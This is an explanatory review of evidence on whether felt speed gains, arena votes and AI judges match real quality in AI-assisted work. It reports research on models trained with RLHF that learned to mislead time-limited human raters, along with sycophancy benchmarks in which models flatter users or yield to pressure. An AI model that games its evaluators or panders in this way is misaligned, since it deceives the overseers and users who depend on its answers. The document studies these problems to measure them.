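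It is unclear whether the gap between felt and measured speed still exists. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean taking 67% less time. That saving is far larger than even the favorable end of the interval for the returning developers. But the survey covered different people, partly with newer tools, and the experiment was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

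Respondents may also have counted work they would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. AI does speed up that task, but the project gains little from it. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median gain they reported was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

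Some respondents appear to have exaggerated their gains. Seven claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though that knowledge could also have made them too pessimistic. The 2025 trial is still the only study METR knows of that compared felt and measured gains in the same people.

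### Better briefs and lower ratings

People can also underrate AI that helps them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people in the United States write two professional briefs with an AI chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a consulting client.

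For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to use a planning aid. After a participant typed a request, the aid showed questions about the message, the intended reader and the desired outcome, then offered choices about how to break the task down. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 participants had the same chatbot without the aid, and nobody had the aid for the second brief.

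| | With the planning aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Participants with the planning aid scored 0.09 points higher after adjustment, or 0.29 standard deviations higher in the raw scores. They were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead on the second brief, for which they also wrote clearer and more structured prompts. Yet after the first brief, they rated the AI's helpfulness 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale and their own sense of control 0.25 points lower.

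The size of the improvement is uncertain. On a subset of 107 briefs, human raters found an advantage of about 0.44 points for both tasks, while the AI judge's scores showed an advantage of less than 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero. The human raters saw the original formatting, which included more headings in briefs written with the aid. The researchers had removed the formatting for the AI judge, which had been sensitive to it. Layout may therefore account for part of the advantage that the human raters found, but the AI judge also used a narrower range of scores.

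The lower helpfulness ratings may have been reasonable. Participants spent 11 more minutes on a brief that the AI judge scored slightly higher, and some may have thought the improvement wasn't worth the time. The extra work was also much easier to notice. Participants had no way to see the improvement, because each person used only one version of the chatbot for the first brief. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.29 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen brief written with the aid scores higher than one written without it only 58% of the time.

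### Ratings and the effort of a conversation

Good work can take a short conversation or a very long one. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tested whether users' ratings reflect the difference. They estimated the effort of a session from its tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes:

interaction cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens

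The AI's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. An AI judge scored the quality of the finished work from 1 to 5. Among the travel plans with the top score, the weighted total ranged from 854 tokens to 60,324, about 70 times as many.

The researchers then checked whether ratings fell as cost rose among sessions of similar quality. The first three ratings in the table come from people who planned trips, analyzed tables or wrote reviews of research. The other three come from students who made charts from a dataset.

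| Rating | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Satisfaction | 184 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness | 42 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Confidence | 42 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only the last column's figures for satisfaction and confidence were statistically significant. Users were less satisfied after costly sessions, but students were more confident in their charts. Imai and colleagues say that users also rated costly sessions as more effective, but a correlation of 0.13 in 42 sessions is too weak to support this. The samples for communication and speed are also too small to rule out a drop as large as the one for satisfaction.

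The researchers conclude that satisfaction, confidence and perceived usefulness measure different things. Comparing satisfaction with confidence is weak evidence for this, because the two ratings come from different people doing different tasks. Confidence and speed make a better comparison, since the same students rated both. Confidence rose with cost while speed ratings hardly changed, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.26. But usefulness ratings correlated with speed ratings at 0.67 and with confidence ratings at 0.56, so the questions overlap considerably.

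None of the users' ratings correlated more than weakly with the AI judge's quality scores. Errors by the judge may explain some of this, although its scores correlated with human scores at 0.68 and 0.74. The judge's standard also differed from the users'. Its rubric for travel plans rewarded named restaurants for each meal, while a traveler may care more about a free afternoon. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that users misjudged their own trips, but they do show that a high user rating was a poor predictor of the rubric score.

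Reviews of research tended to be better when the conversation was longer, while charts tended to be worse. A user who spends an hour refining a literature review may therefore be right to feel more confident in it, especially if they spent part of that hour checking sources.

### Why AI can feel faster than it is

The developers estimated a 20% saving, close to the 24% they had forecast, so they may have largely repeated what they had expected. Experiments with product descriptions show that expectations can influence ratings, but the METR trial did not vary what developers expected.

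Forgetting the time spent waiting for the AI can't explain much of the gap in the 2025 trial, because waiting took up only about 4% of developers' time in the recorded tasks with AI. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took another 9%. If a developer forgot all the time spent waiting, reviewing and cleaning up, a 119-minute task would still seem to have taken about 104 minutes, well above the 80 that developers remembered. The explanation is also untested, because nobody asked developers to estimate their waiting time. Waiting may matter more with newer agents that work alone for longer.

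Low effort is a more plausible explanation. One developer told Becker and colleagues that work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference, and the trial did not measure effort. The planning experiment comes closer to testing this, because the aid increased workload and lowered helpfulness ratings. But the aid also took time and reduced people's sense of control, so the experiment can't show which of these changed the ratings. The researchers also didn't ask participants how fast they had worked.

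Finally, people may mistake fluent output for progress. An AI can write plausible code in seconds, but the developer still has to check whether it works. Developers in the METR trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it by hand. Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which fluent lecturers made students feel they had learned more without improving their performance. The trial did not test whether AI-written code has a similar effect. To find out, researchers could show developers identical code at different speeds, add the same total delay to each task, and ask them right after each task how long it had taken.

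## Preference votes that rewarded confidence, length and citations

Fluent text can also sway people whose only task is to compare answers. In a public arena, people choose between two answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them. This avoids two weaknesses of ordinary ratings, where people see only one answer and may be influenced by the product's name. But an answer can still win because it is long, sounds confident or cites many sources, even if it is wrong.

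### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes two years later, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers, labeled A and B. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons, described in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026): A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The platform's creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, say they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same scale (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

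The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a score s and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The difference in scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. If B wins 60% of its votes against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and B's score is 0.41 higher than C's. A's score is then 1.50 higher than C's, which means odds of 4.5 to 1. The formula therefore predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even if no one has voted on that pair. Real votes are never this consistent, so the site calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

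A score summarizes which answers people chose, but not why. If voters like long answers, a wordy model rises in the ranking just as an accurate one does.

### Correcting the ranking for length

Researchers can estimate the effect of length by adding it to the formula:

log odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, fitted equations of this kind to votes on models that search the web. For length, they found a β of 0.334. They normalized the differences, so one unit is probably about one standard deviation. Suppose that A is slightly better than B and leads by 0.285 when their answers are equally long:

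| Length of A's answer | A's expected share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One unit shorter than B's | 49% |
| The same as B's | 57% |
| One unit longer than B's | 65% |

If A usually writes one unit more than B, a simple ranking will assume that A beats B 65% of the time, while the corrected ranking uses 57%. The regression can separate the effect of quality from the effect of length because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, nobody could tell from the votes whether a model won because its answers were better or because they were longer.

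The correction only works for features that someone has measured. A program can easily count words, headings and links, but it is harder to measure a confident tone or the agreeableness that users preferred in the sycophancy experiments. In the model with two ingredients, the correction removes part of the surface appeal but doesn't make voters better at noticing quality, so the corrected score still won't reflect a false claim that they overlooked.

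Controlling for style can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and a regression on votes can't distinguish voters who valued the extra content from voters who were impressed by the extra words. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, citations and types of source together, the models' scores moved closer to one another, especially those of the top three models from the search company Perplexity. Voters may have been rewarding style, or the better models in a family may also write longer answers and cite more. The researchers note that factual accuracy may correlate with the number of citations.

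A single correction also averages over different tasks. For prompts that asked for a fact, β was 0.156, less than half the overall value of 0.334. A ranking that applied 0.334 everywhere would penalize long answers to factual questions too heavily.

### Citations that did not support the claim

Search Arena was a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web access. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Voters preferred answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209).

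To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the pages cited in them, more than 20,000 in all. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to split each answer into claims with their citations and label each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of these labels. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to the regression.

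| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Share of votes with one unit more, in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, but there may have been too few to detect one. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them.

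The last two coefficients are nearly equal, but each has a margin of error of at least 0.14, by a rough calculation based on about 800 conversations. Supporting citations could therefore have won noticeably more votes than irrelevant ones. If Gemini confused the two labels, that would also have pulled the coefficients together. The researchers also normalized each feature, so one unit of irrelevant citations may be a different number of links from one unit of supporting citations.

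The results are also correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations of every type, so part of both coefficients may reflect length. To show that an irrelevant link wins votes, researchers would have to add one to an answer and change nothing else.

Still, voters are unlikely to tell accurate citations from inaccurate ones, because they would have to open the pages and read them, and few people will do that for a free website that asks which answer they like better. Trusting the links unread is a practical problem. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) found that inaccurate citations were common in an automated test of three popular search assistants.

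Voters' preferences among sources are harder to call mistakes. Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better than others, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. In one case that Miroyan and colleagues looked at, a user asked for sports news. The voter seems to have chosen well, because the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages and was more up to date than the losing answer, which cited Wikipedia.

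Models that are about equally accurate can get very different results in preference votes. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, ten of the models scored between 89% and 93%, but their average win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini with search was right on 91.2% of the questions and won 29.3% of its contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search was right on 90.6% and won 66.7%.

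The votes therefore measured something that this test did not. It may well have been valuable, since only about a fifth of the arena's prompts asked for a simple fact and most needed analysis, advice or a summary. But Gemini's lead did not mean that it got more facts right, at least on questions of this kind.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of length by keeping an answer fixed and changing only the explanation that came with it. They did this with 301 people in two experiments, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

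The researchers used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They first recorded each model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being correct. The model then wrote an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

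Steyvers and colleagues compared people's estimates with the model's confidence on two measures. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the two match the actual rate of correct answers. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 55 questions out of 100, a person who says "55% likely" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers at all.

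When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did.

In the other experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. This supports the suspicion that arena voters favor long answers partly because they are long, though the participants in this experiment were judging correctness, not choosing between two answers.

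The overestimation may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions with an even spread of model confidence, so many were difficult for the models. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%. A person used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions without misjudging any particular explanation. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, because the researchers varied length within the experiment.

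Both gaps narrowed when the explanations were worded less certainly where the model's confidence was lower. But the improvement is limited, because a model's confidence only partly tracks whether it is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests on realistic factual questions, in which models are typically more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. Even a user who knew the model's exact confidence would therefore trust some wrong answers and doubt some right ones.

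### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

A model may also lose votes when it honestly expresses doubt. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo added hidden instructions that made models answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things. One group of paid raters scored each answer's overall quality and another group marked errors. The cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, though partly because the instruction made models refuse reasonable requests more often (24% of the time, compared with 3.5% without it).

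The authors also checked some of the answers carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with a factual error was:

| Instruction to the model | According to the raters | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters thought assertive answers contained the fewest factual errors, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they noticed fewer than one in ten of the errors in assertive answers and at most about three in five of those in cautious ones.

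The authors' column is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with about 6, 12 and 14 errors in groups of roughly 50 to 60 answers, so the true error rates may not have differed. The authors also knew what they were looking for. But even if all three kinds of answer were equally accurate, the raters' figures should not have fallen by two thirds from the cautious answers to the assertive ones.

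In a related experiment, the raters' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a coefficient that corrects for chance, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. But a confident tone made raters overlook some errors, and two raters who overlook the same error also agree. When the researchers showed raters an answer written for a different prompt, the raters marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although its facts had not changed. Their poor overall impression of the answer apparently made them see errors in it.

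The models in this study are long out of date, but later experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, using other models and another method, also found that people's confidence in an answer depended on how certain the explanation sounded.

### When developers train a model on votes

If raters overlook errors in convincing answers, a model trained to please them may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

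They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with rewards from a model of Chatbot Arena votes and the other with rewards from a model of people's ratings on the same kind of task. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Raters then had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program to judge whether the answers were correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct.

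| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

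Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second row, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The time limits probably made errors easier to miss, and Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable raters. The outcome may also depend on the reward, since the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not strongly favor distorting answers. But they used it only to choose among finished answers, not to train a model.

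### How well votes match expert judgment

Defenders of arena votes can point out that experts mostly agreed with a sample of them. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written each answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest, looking up factual claims. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

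But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these contests, and a voter who always chose it without reading anything would have agreed with the experts more often than the real voters did. The last two columns below are calculated from the published win rates and are approximate because they leave out ties.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Expert | Agreement with the real voters | Agreement with a voter who always chose GPT-4 Turbo | Kappa, real voters and expert |
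|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 72.8% | 89.4% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 77.8% | 86.9% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 73.8% | 82.5% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 83.1% | 89.4% | 0.42 |

With so few contests, each kappa could easily be off by 0.2 or more, and the same rate of agreement produces a lower kappa when one verdict is rare. Kappa between the experts was about 0.51 for the contests with Llama 2 and 0.16 for those with GPT-3.5, so even careful judges often disagreed about when the weaker model had won. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well voters judged individual answers.

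However, a leaderboard can rank models correctly even when some votes are wrong. The voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 81% of the time and over GPT-3.5 76% of the time, while the experts preferred it 83% to 89% of the time. The voters understated the gaps but put the models in the same order as the experts. Random voting mistakes generally shrink the gaps without changing the order, and more votes make the order more certain.

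The check is less informative about models of similar quality, which leaderboard readers most need help comparing. Suppose B is slightly better than A and leads by 0.1 when their answers are equally long, but A's answers are one unit longer. With the length coefficient from Search Arena, A would win about 56% of the votes and rank above B. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

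In 2025, Search Arena made a later comparison with a more varied set of contests. Three experts reviewed 100 of them, and after the researchers left out ties, the experts' choices matched the users' in 68% of cases, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Random choices would have matched in 50%, so this is clear evidence that the votes are not random, which is what Miroyan and colleagues wanted to establish. If the experts had picked the better answer 90% of the time and the users' mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the users would have picked it about 73% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted.

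Neither comparison reports agreement by type of question, but the reasons for disagreement give some evidence of how it varies. Chiang and colleagues found that experts disagreed with each other mostly when a prompt had no single right answer. Ordinary voters disagreed further with the experts mostly because they made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Votes are therefore probably most trustworthy on matters of taste, where the user's preference is close to what one wants to measure, and least trustworthy on questions that require looking something up.

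Even on factual questions, though, voters can recognize some improvements without citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the general arena, with citations turned off in the search version. Neither version won significantly more often across all 544 contests, but voters preferred the one with search on requests for a fact (p = 0.012). Because the researchers tested several kinds of request, this result could more easily have arisen by chance than its p-value suggests. They attribute the preference to the precise figures, dates and names that web searches supply. Voters could see that an answer was precise, but they would still have had to check whether the figures were right.

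## Agreement figures that hid disagreement about the important cases

Graduate students checked the votes in Chatbot Arena, and much of the agreement arose because one model won most of the contests. Something similar can happen when researchers test an AI judge against people. If nearly every item deserves the same label, the judge and the people will agree on nearly every item even if they disagree about all the exceptions, which are often what the judge is supposed to find.

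### An AI judge and human raters with no flags in common

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's support for a claim shifts towards what the user seems to believe. It used about 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, with some prompts written as if by believers and others as if by skeptics. AI judges estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. A score of 20 means a model's answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance.

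A model should change its answer if the user supplies good new evidence. Two AI judges therefore checked every prompt for new evidence, and the researchers dropped any prompt that either judge flagged. To test this screen, the researchers compared its flags with the median human rating on 77 prompts and found that they matched on 92% of them.

| | People saw new evidence | People saw none |
|---|---|---|
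| AI judge saw new evidence | 0 | 1 |
| AI judge saw none | 5 | 71 |

All the agreement comes from the 71 prompts that neither side flagged. The judge flagged one prompt, and the people flagged five others. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the people on 72 of the 77 prompts (93.5%), slightly more than the real judge did.

Kappa exposes the problem. The agreement expected by chance is (1/77 × 5/77) + (76/77 × 72/77), or 0.9238, and the observed agreement is 71/77, or 0.9221. So

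κ = (0.9221 − 0.9238) ÷ (1 − 0.9238) ≈ −0.02

This doesn't show that the judge was bad, either. The judge flagged only one prompt, and a random pick would have had a 94% chance of missing all five that the people chose. If the judge had flagged one of those five instead, kappa would have been 0.32.

Botas and colleagues call this check uninformative because there were few flags and the raters were confused by the question, which came straight after a different one to save money. Some of the five human flags may therefore be mistakes.

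The two AI judges showed a similar pattern when compared with each other on thousands of prompts. They agreed on 98.4% of the prompts, with a kappa of 0.28. One flagged 0.6% of the prompts and the other 1.5%. These figures imply that, of the prompts flagged by at least one judge, only about 15% were flagged by both. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but the judges still agreed poorly about what counts as new evidence.

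The score itself depends more on the judges' estimates of support, and the evidence for those is better. Their estimates correlated with the median human estimate at 0.77 for answers (147 items) and 0.83 for the user's stance (114 items). A judge that gave every item the same value could not achieve these correlations. The human estimates were noisy, since 71% of the ratings of answers took less than the expected reading time, although the researchers discarded ratings from people who failed an attention check. In another test, which needed no human raters, the judges scored the same answers against a claim and against its negation. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and their sum was off by only 0.03 on average.

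### A kappa of 0.71 that did not reproduce

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used an AI judge to score 8,830 answers from eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy. The paper's first version reported a kappa of 0.71 among three human raters and presented this as confirmation that sycophancy was well defined.

Keough has withdrawn that figure because he could not reproduce it from his data. It seems to have come from an early draft in which three raters labeled 18 answers. He had excluded a fourth rater who agreed with no one. Excluding such a rater always raises measured agreement, but it improves the labels only if that rater was wrong.

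The corrected figures come from five raters and 73 answers:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of nine pairs of raters | 0.58 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of all ten pairs | 0.52 |
| Severity from 1 to 5, average of all ten pairs | 0.21 |
| All five raters together, on the answers they all rated | 0.31 |

In the tenth pair, one rater gave the same label to all 18 answers they shared. Keough calls kappa undefined here and records it as zero. Under Cohen's formula, kappa is zero if the other rater used both labels, and undefined only if both raters gave the same label to every answer. Keough does not say whether the 0.31 figure is for the verdict or for severity.

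The raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. Part of the drop may come from the finer scale, since ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses. But the AI judge's results had the same split. It agreed with the human verdict on 96% of the answers (kappa 0.78), but its severity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human scores, even though rank correlation gives some credit for near misses.

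Even the kappa of 0.78 rests on very few cases. People called nine of the 73 answers sycophantic, and the judge flagged six of those nine and none of the other 64. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were members of his family, so he treats their ratings as a consistency check and not as independent evidence.

The judge's yes-or-no verdict depended on whether the model had refused or gone along with a request, not on how much it had flattered the user. In one conversation, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow". The model called it a breakthrough and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave this answer 5 out of 5 for sycophancy, but its verdict was that the model had challenged the user. Nearly 19% of answers scored at least 3 for sycophancy and still passed.

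Keough then had three more AI judges score 1,200 of the answers. The median gap between the highest and lowest of the four judges' scores was zero, but the average gap depended on how severe the original judge had found the sycophancy:

| Severity according to the original judge | Average gap between highest and lowest score |
|---|---|
| None or almost none | 0.14 |
| Mild | 1.39 |
| Moderate | 1.66 |
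| Severe | 0.63 |

The judges agreed overall because most answers contained no sycophancy. They disagreed most about the mild and moderate cases, which a severity scale is supposed to tell apart. Sorting by one judge's scores exaggerates this disagreement a little, because a rare category contains a disproportionate share of that judge's errors. But the judges agreed fairly well about severe cases, which were the rarest.

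### Scores within one point of each other

Researchers often count two scores as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point. This makes sense when the choice between a 3 and a 4 is nearly arbitrary, but it is very lenient on a five-point scale. Suppose two raters each give 10% of items a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, and that their scores are unrelated. They will be within one point of each other 66% of the time. A third rater who gives everything a 3 will be within one point of either of them 80% of the time.

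In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) built a team of AI agents that design objects using topology optimization, a method of calculating where an object needs material. The agents had to produce phone stands and beams with branches like a tree's. An AI judge scored 50 designs of each kind from 1 to 5, and four people scored the same designs with the same instructions. The ranges below cover the different pairs of raters.

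| Designs and raters | Same score | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone stands, two people | 40–66% | 84–96% | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Phone stands, a person and the AI judge | 30–32% | 66–76% | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Beams, two people | 40–46% | 80–98% | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| Beams, a person and the AI judge | 10–25% | 58–75% | −0.11 to 0.02 |

On every measure in the table, the judge's highest agreement with a person about the phone stands was lower than the lowest agreement between two people. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the two levels of agreement were in a comparable range and that the judge might serve as a fifth rater, but the table does not support this.

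A weighted kappa would be fairer here, but ordinary kappa's strictness doesn't explain the result for the beams. The judge gave the same score as a person in 20% of all pairs, while the reported kappa implies that unrelated scores would have matched in about 25%.

The averages don't show this disagreement, because the judge's mean score for the beams was 3.00 and the people's was 2.97. The judge gave 89% of the beams a score between 2 and 4, whereas people gave 1s and 5s more often. The most common combination was a 2 from a person and a 3 from the judge.

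Individual scores matter in this system because the agents are supposed to build each new design on the best one so far. If the judge gives a 3 to good and bad designs alike, the agents have little basis for choosing which one to build on. The system met the designer's request in six of ten attempts at a phone stand, compared with one of ten when the agents could see neither the designs nor the history of earlier attempts. But that comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because the agents lost the images as well as the judge's comments.

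### The same score for different reasons

Two raters can also give the same score after noticing different things. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that pressured them to misbehave. In one, a model criticizes a flawed business plan and the user replies that they have experience with a startup accelerator. The model should maintain its criticism, and it fails if it gives way to the claimed authority without new evidence.

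An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 and marked which pass criteria (good behaviors) and fail criteria (bad behaviors) it observed. Five people did the same for each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score and were within one point of it for 84% of the conversations.

To compare the criteria, Petrova and Burden used the F1 score, which ignores everything that neither side selected:

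F1 = 2 × (selected by both) ÷ (2 × selected by both + selected by only one)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. The judge's F1 against the majority of people was 0.69 on the pass criteria but only 0.11 on the fail criteria. A score of 0.11 means that for every fail criterion that both the judge and the majority selected, there were about 16 that only one of them selected.

Petrova and Burden say that people and the judge often reach similar verdicts but cite different reasons. The scores may be enough to rank models, but a developer who wants to fix a model also needs the reasons. If the judge gives a conversation a 2 because the model gave in to pressure, and people give it a 2 because the model was evasive from the start, the developer doesn't know which behavior to change.

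The judge may not be the cause of the low figure. Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may be ambiguous or the rating interface unsuitable. They compared the judge with the majority but did not compare individual raters with each other, so a human rater might have done no better. The judge had scored only eight of the 50 conversations as clear failures, so there may also have been few fail criteria.

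### When one label is rare

Botas and colleagues explain the low kappa between their two AI judges by arguing that kappa is misleading when one label is rare. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If two raters each correctly label 90% of sycophantic answers and 90% of the others, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are sycophantic, but only 0.12 when 2% are.

But the low kappa also reflects a real problem. When only 2% of answers are sycophantic, each rater flags 11.6% of all answers, and about 85% of those flags are false alarms. The raters' skill hasn't changed, but their labels have become much less useful for finding sycophantic answers.

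How to interpret an agreement figure depends on what the labels are for, as an example in *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows. In 26 contests between two chatbots, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, the human raters were unanimous. They preferred GPT-3.5 in 24, and an AI judge preferred it in all 26. Percent agreement between the judge and the humans was 92%, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess use all labels equally often, was 0.85.

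The judge correctly identified the better chatbot, and Randolph's kappa, which Elangovan and colleagues recommend for such lopsided contests, reflects that. But the judge missed both exceptions, so alpha is the better guide if the purpose is to recognize them. Randolph's kappa is a poor choice for a screen, because it would be 0.84 even for the new-evidence screen in *Pander Score*, where the judge and the people had no flags in common.

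No single coefficient is enough for every purpose, so researchers should publish the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate whichever one they need. They should also report agreement on each label separately. For the flagged label, this is the same calculation as F1. For the unflagged label, the formula is the same but uses the items both raters left unflagged in place of those both flagged. The figures below compare the AI judges with people in two of the studies.

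| | *Pander Score*, new evidence | *The Granularity Gap*, verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 96% |
| Kappa | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on the flagged label | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on the unflagged label | 96% | 98% |
| People's flags that the judge also raised | 0 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 0% to 52% | 30% to 93% |

The two judges look almost equally good by percent agreement but very different by agreement on the flagged label. But the confidence intervals overlap, so both judges might find about 40% of the cases that people flag. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points would require about 100 flagged items, and each study had fewer than ten.

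### Separating items by how much people vary

An overall figure also combines items that people agree on and items that they don't. Elangovan and colleagues examined this using Claude 3 Sonnet as the AI judge and MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| People who gave the most common label | Share of items | Alpha among the people | Alpha, majority and AI judge | Percent agreement, majority and AI judge |
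|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

In the first row, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. The other rows show that this impression comes from the items on which people disagreed. When all five people gave the same label, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar set of sentences.

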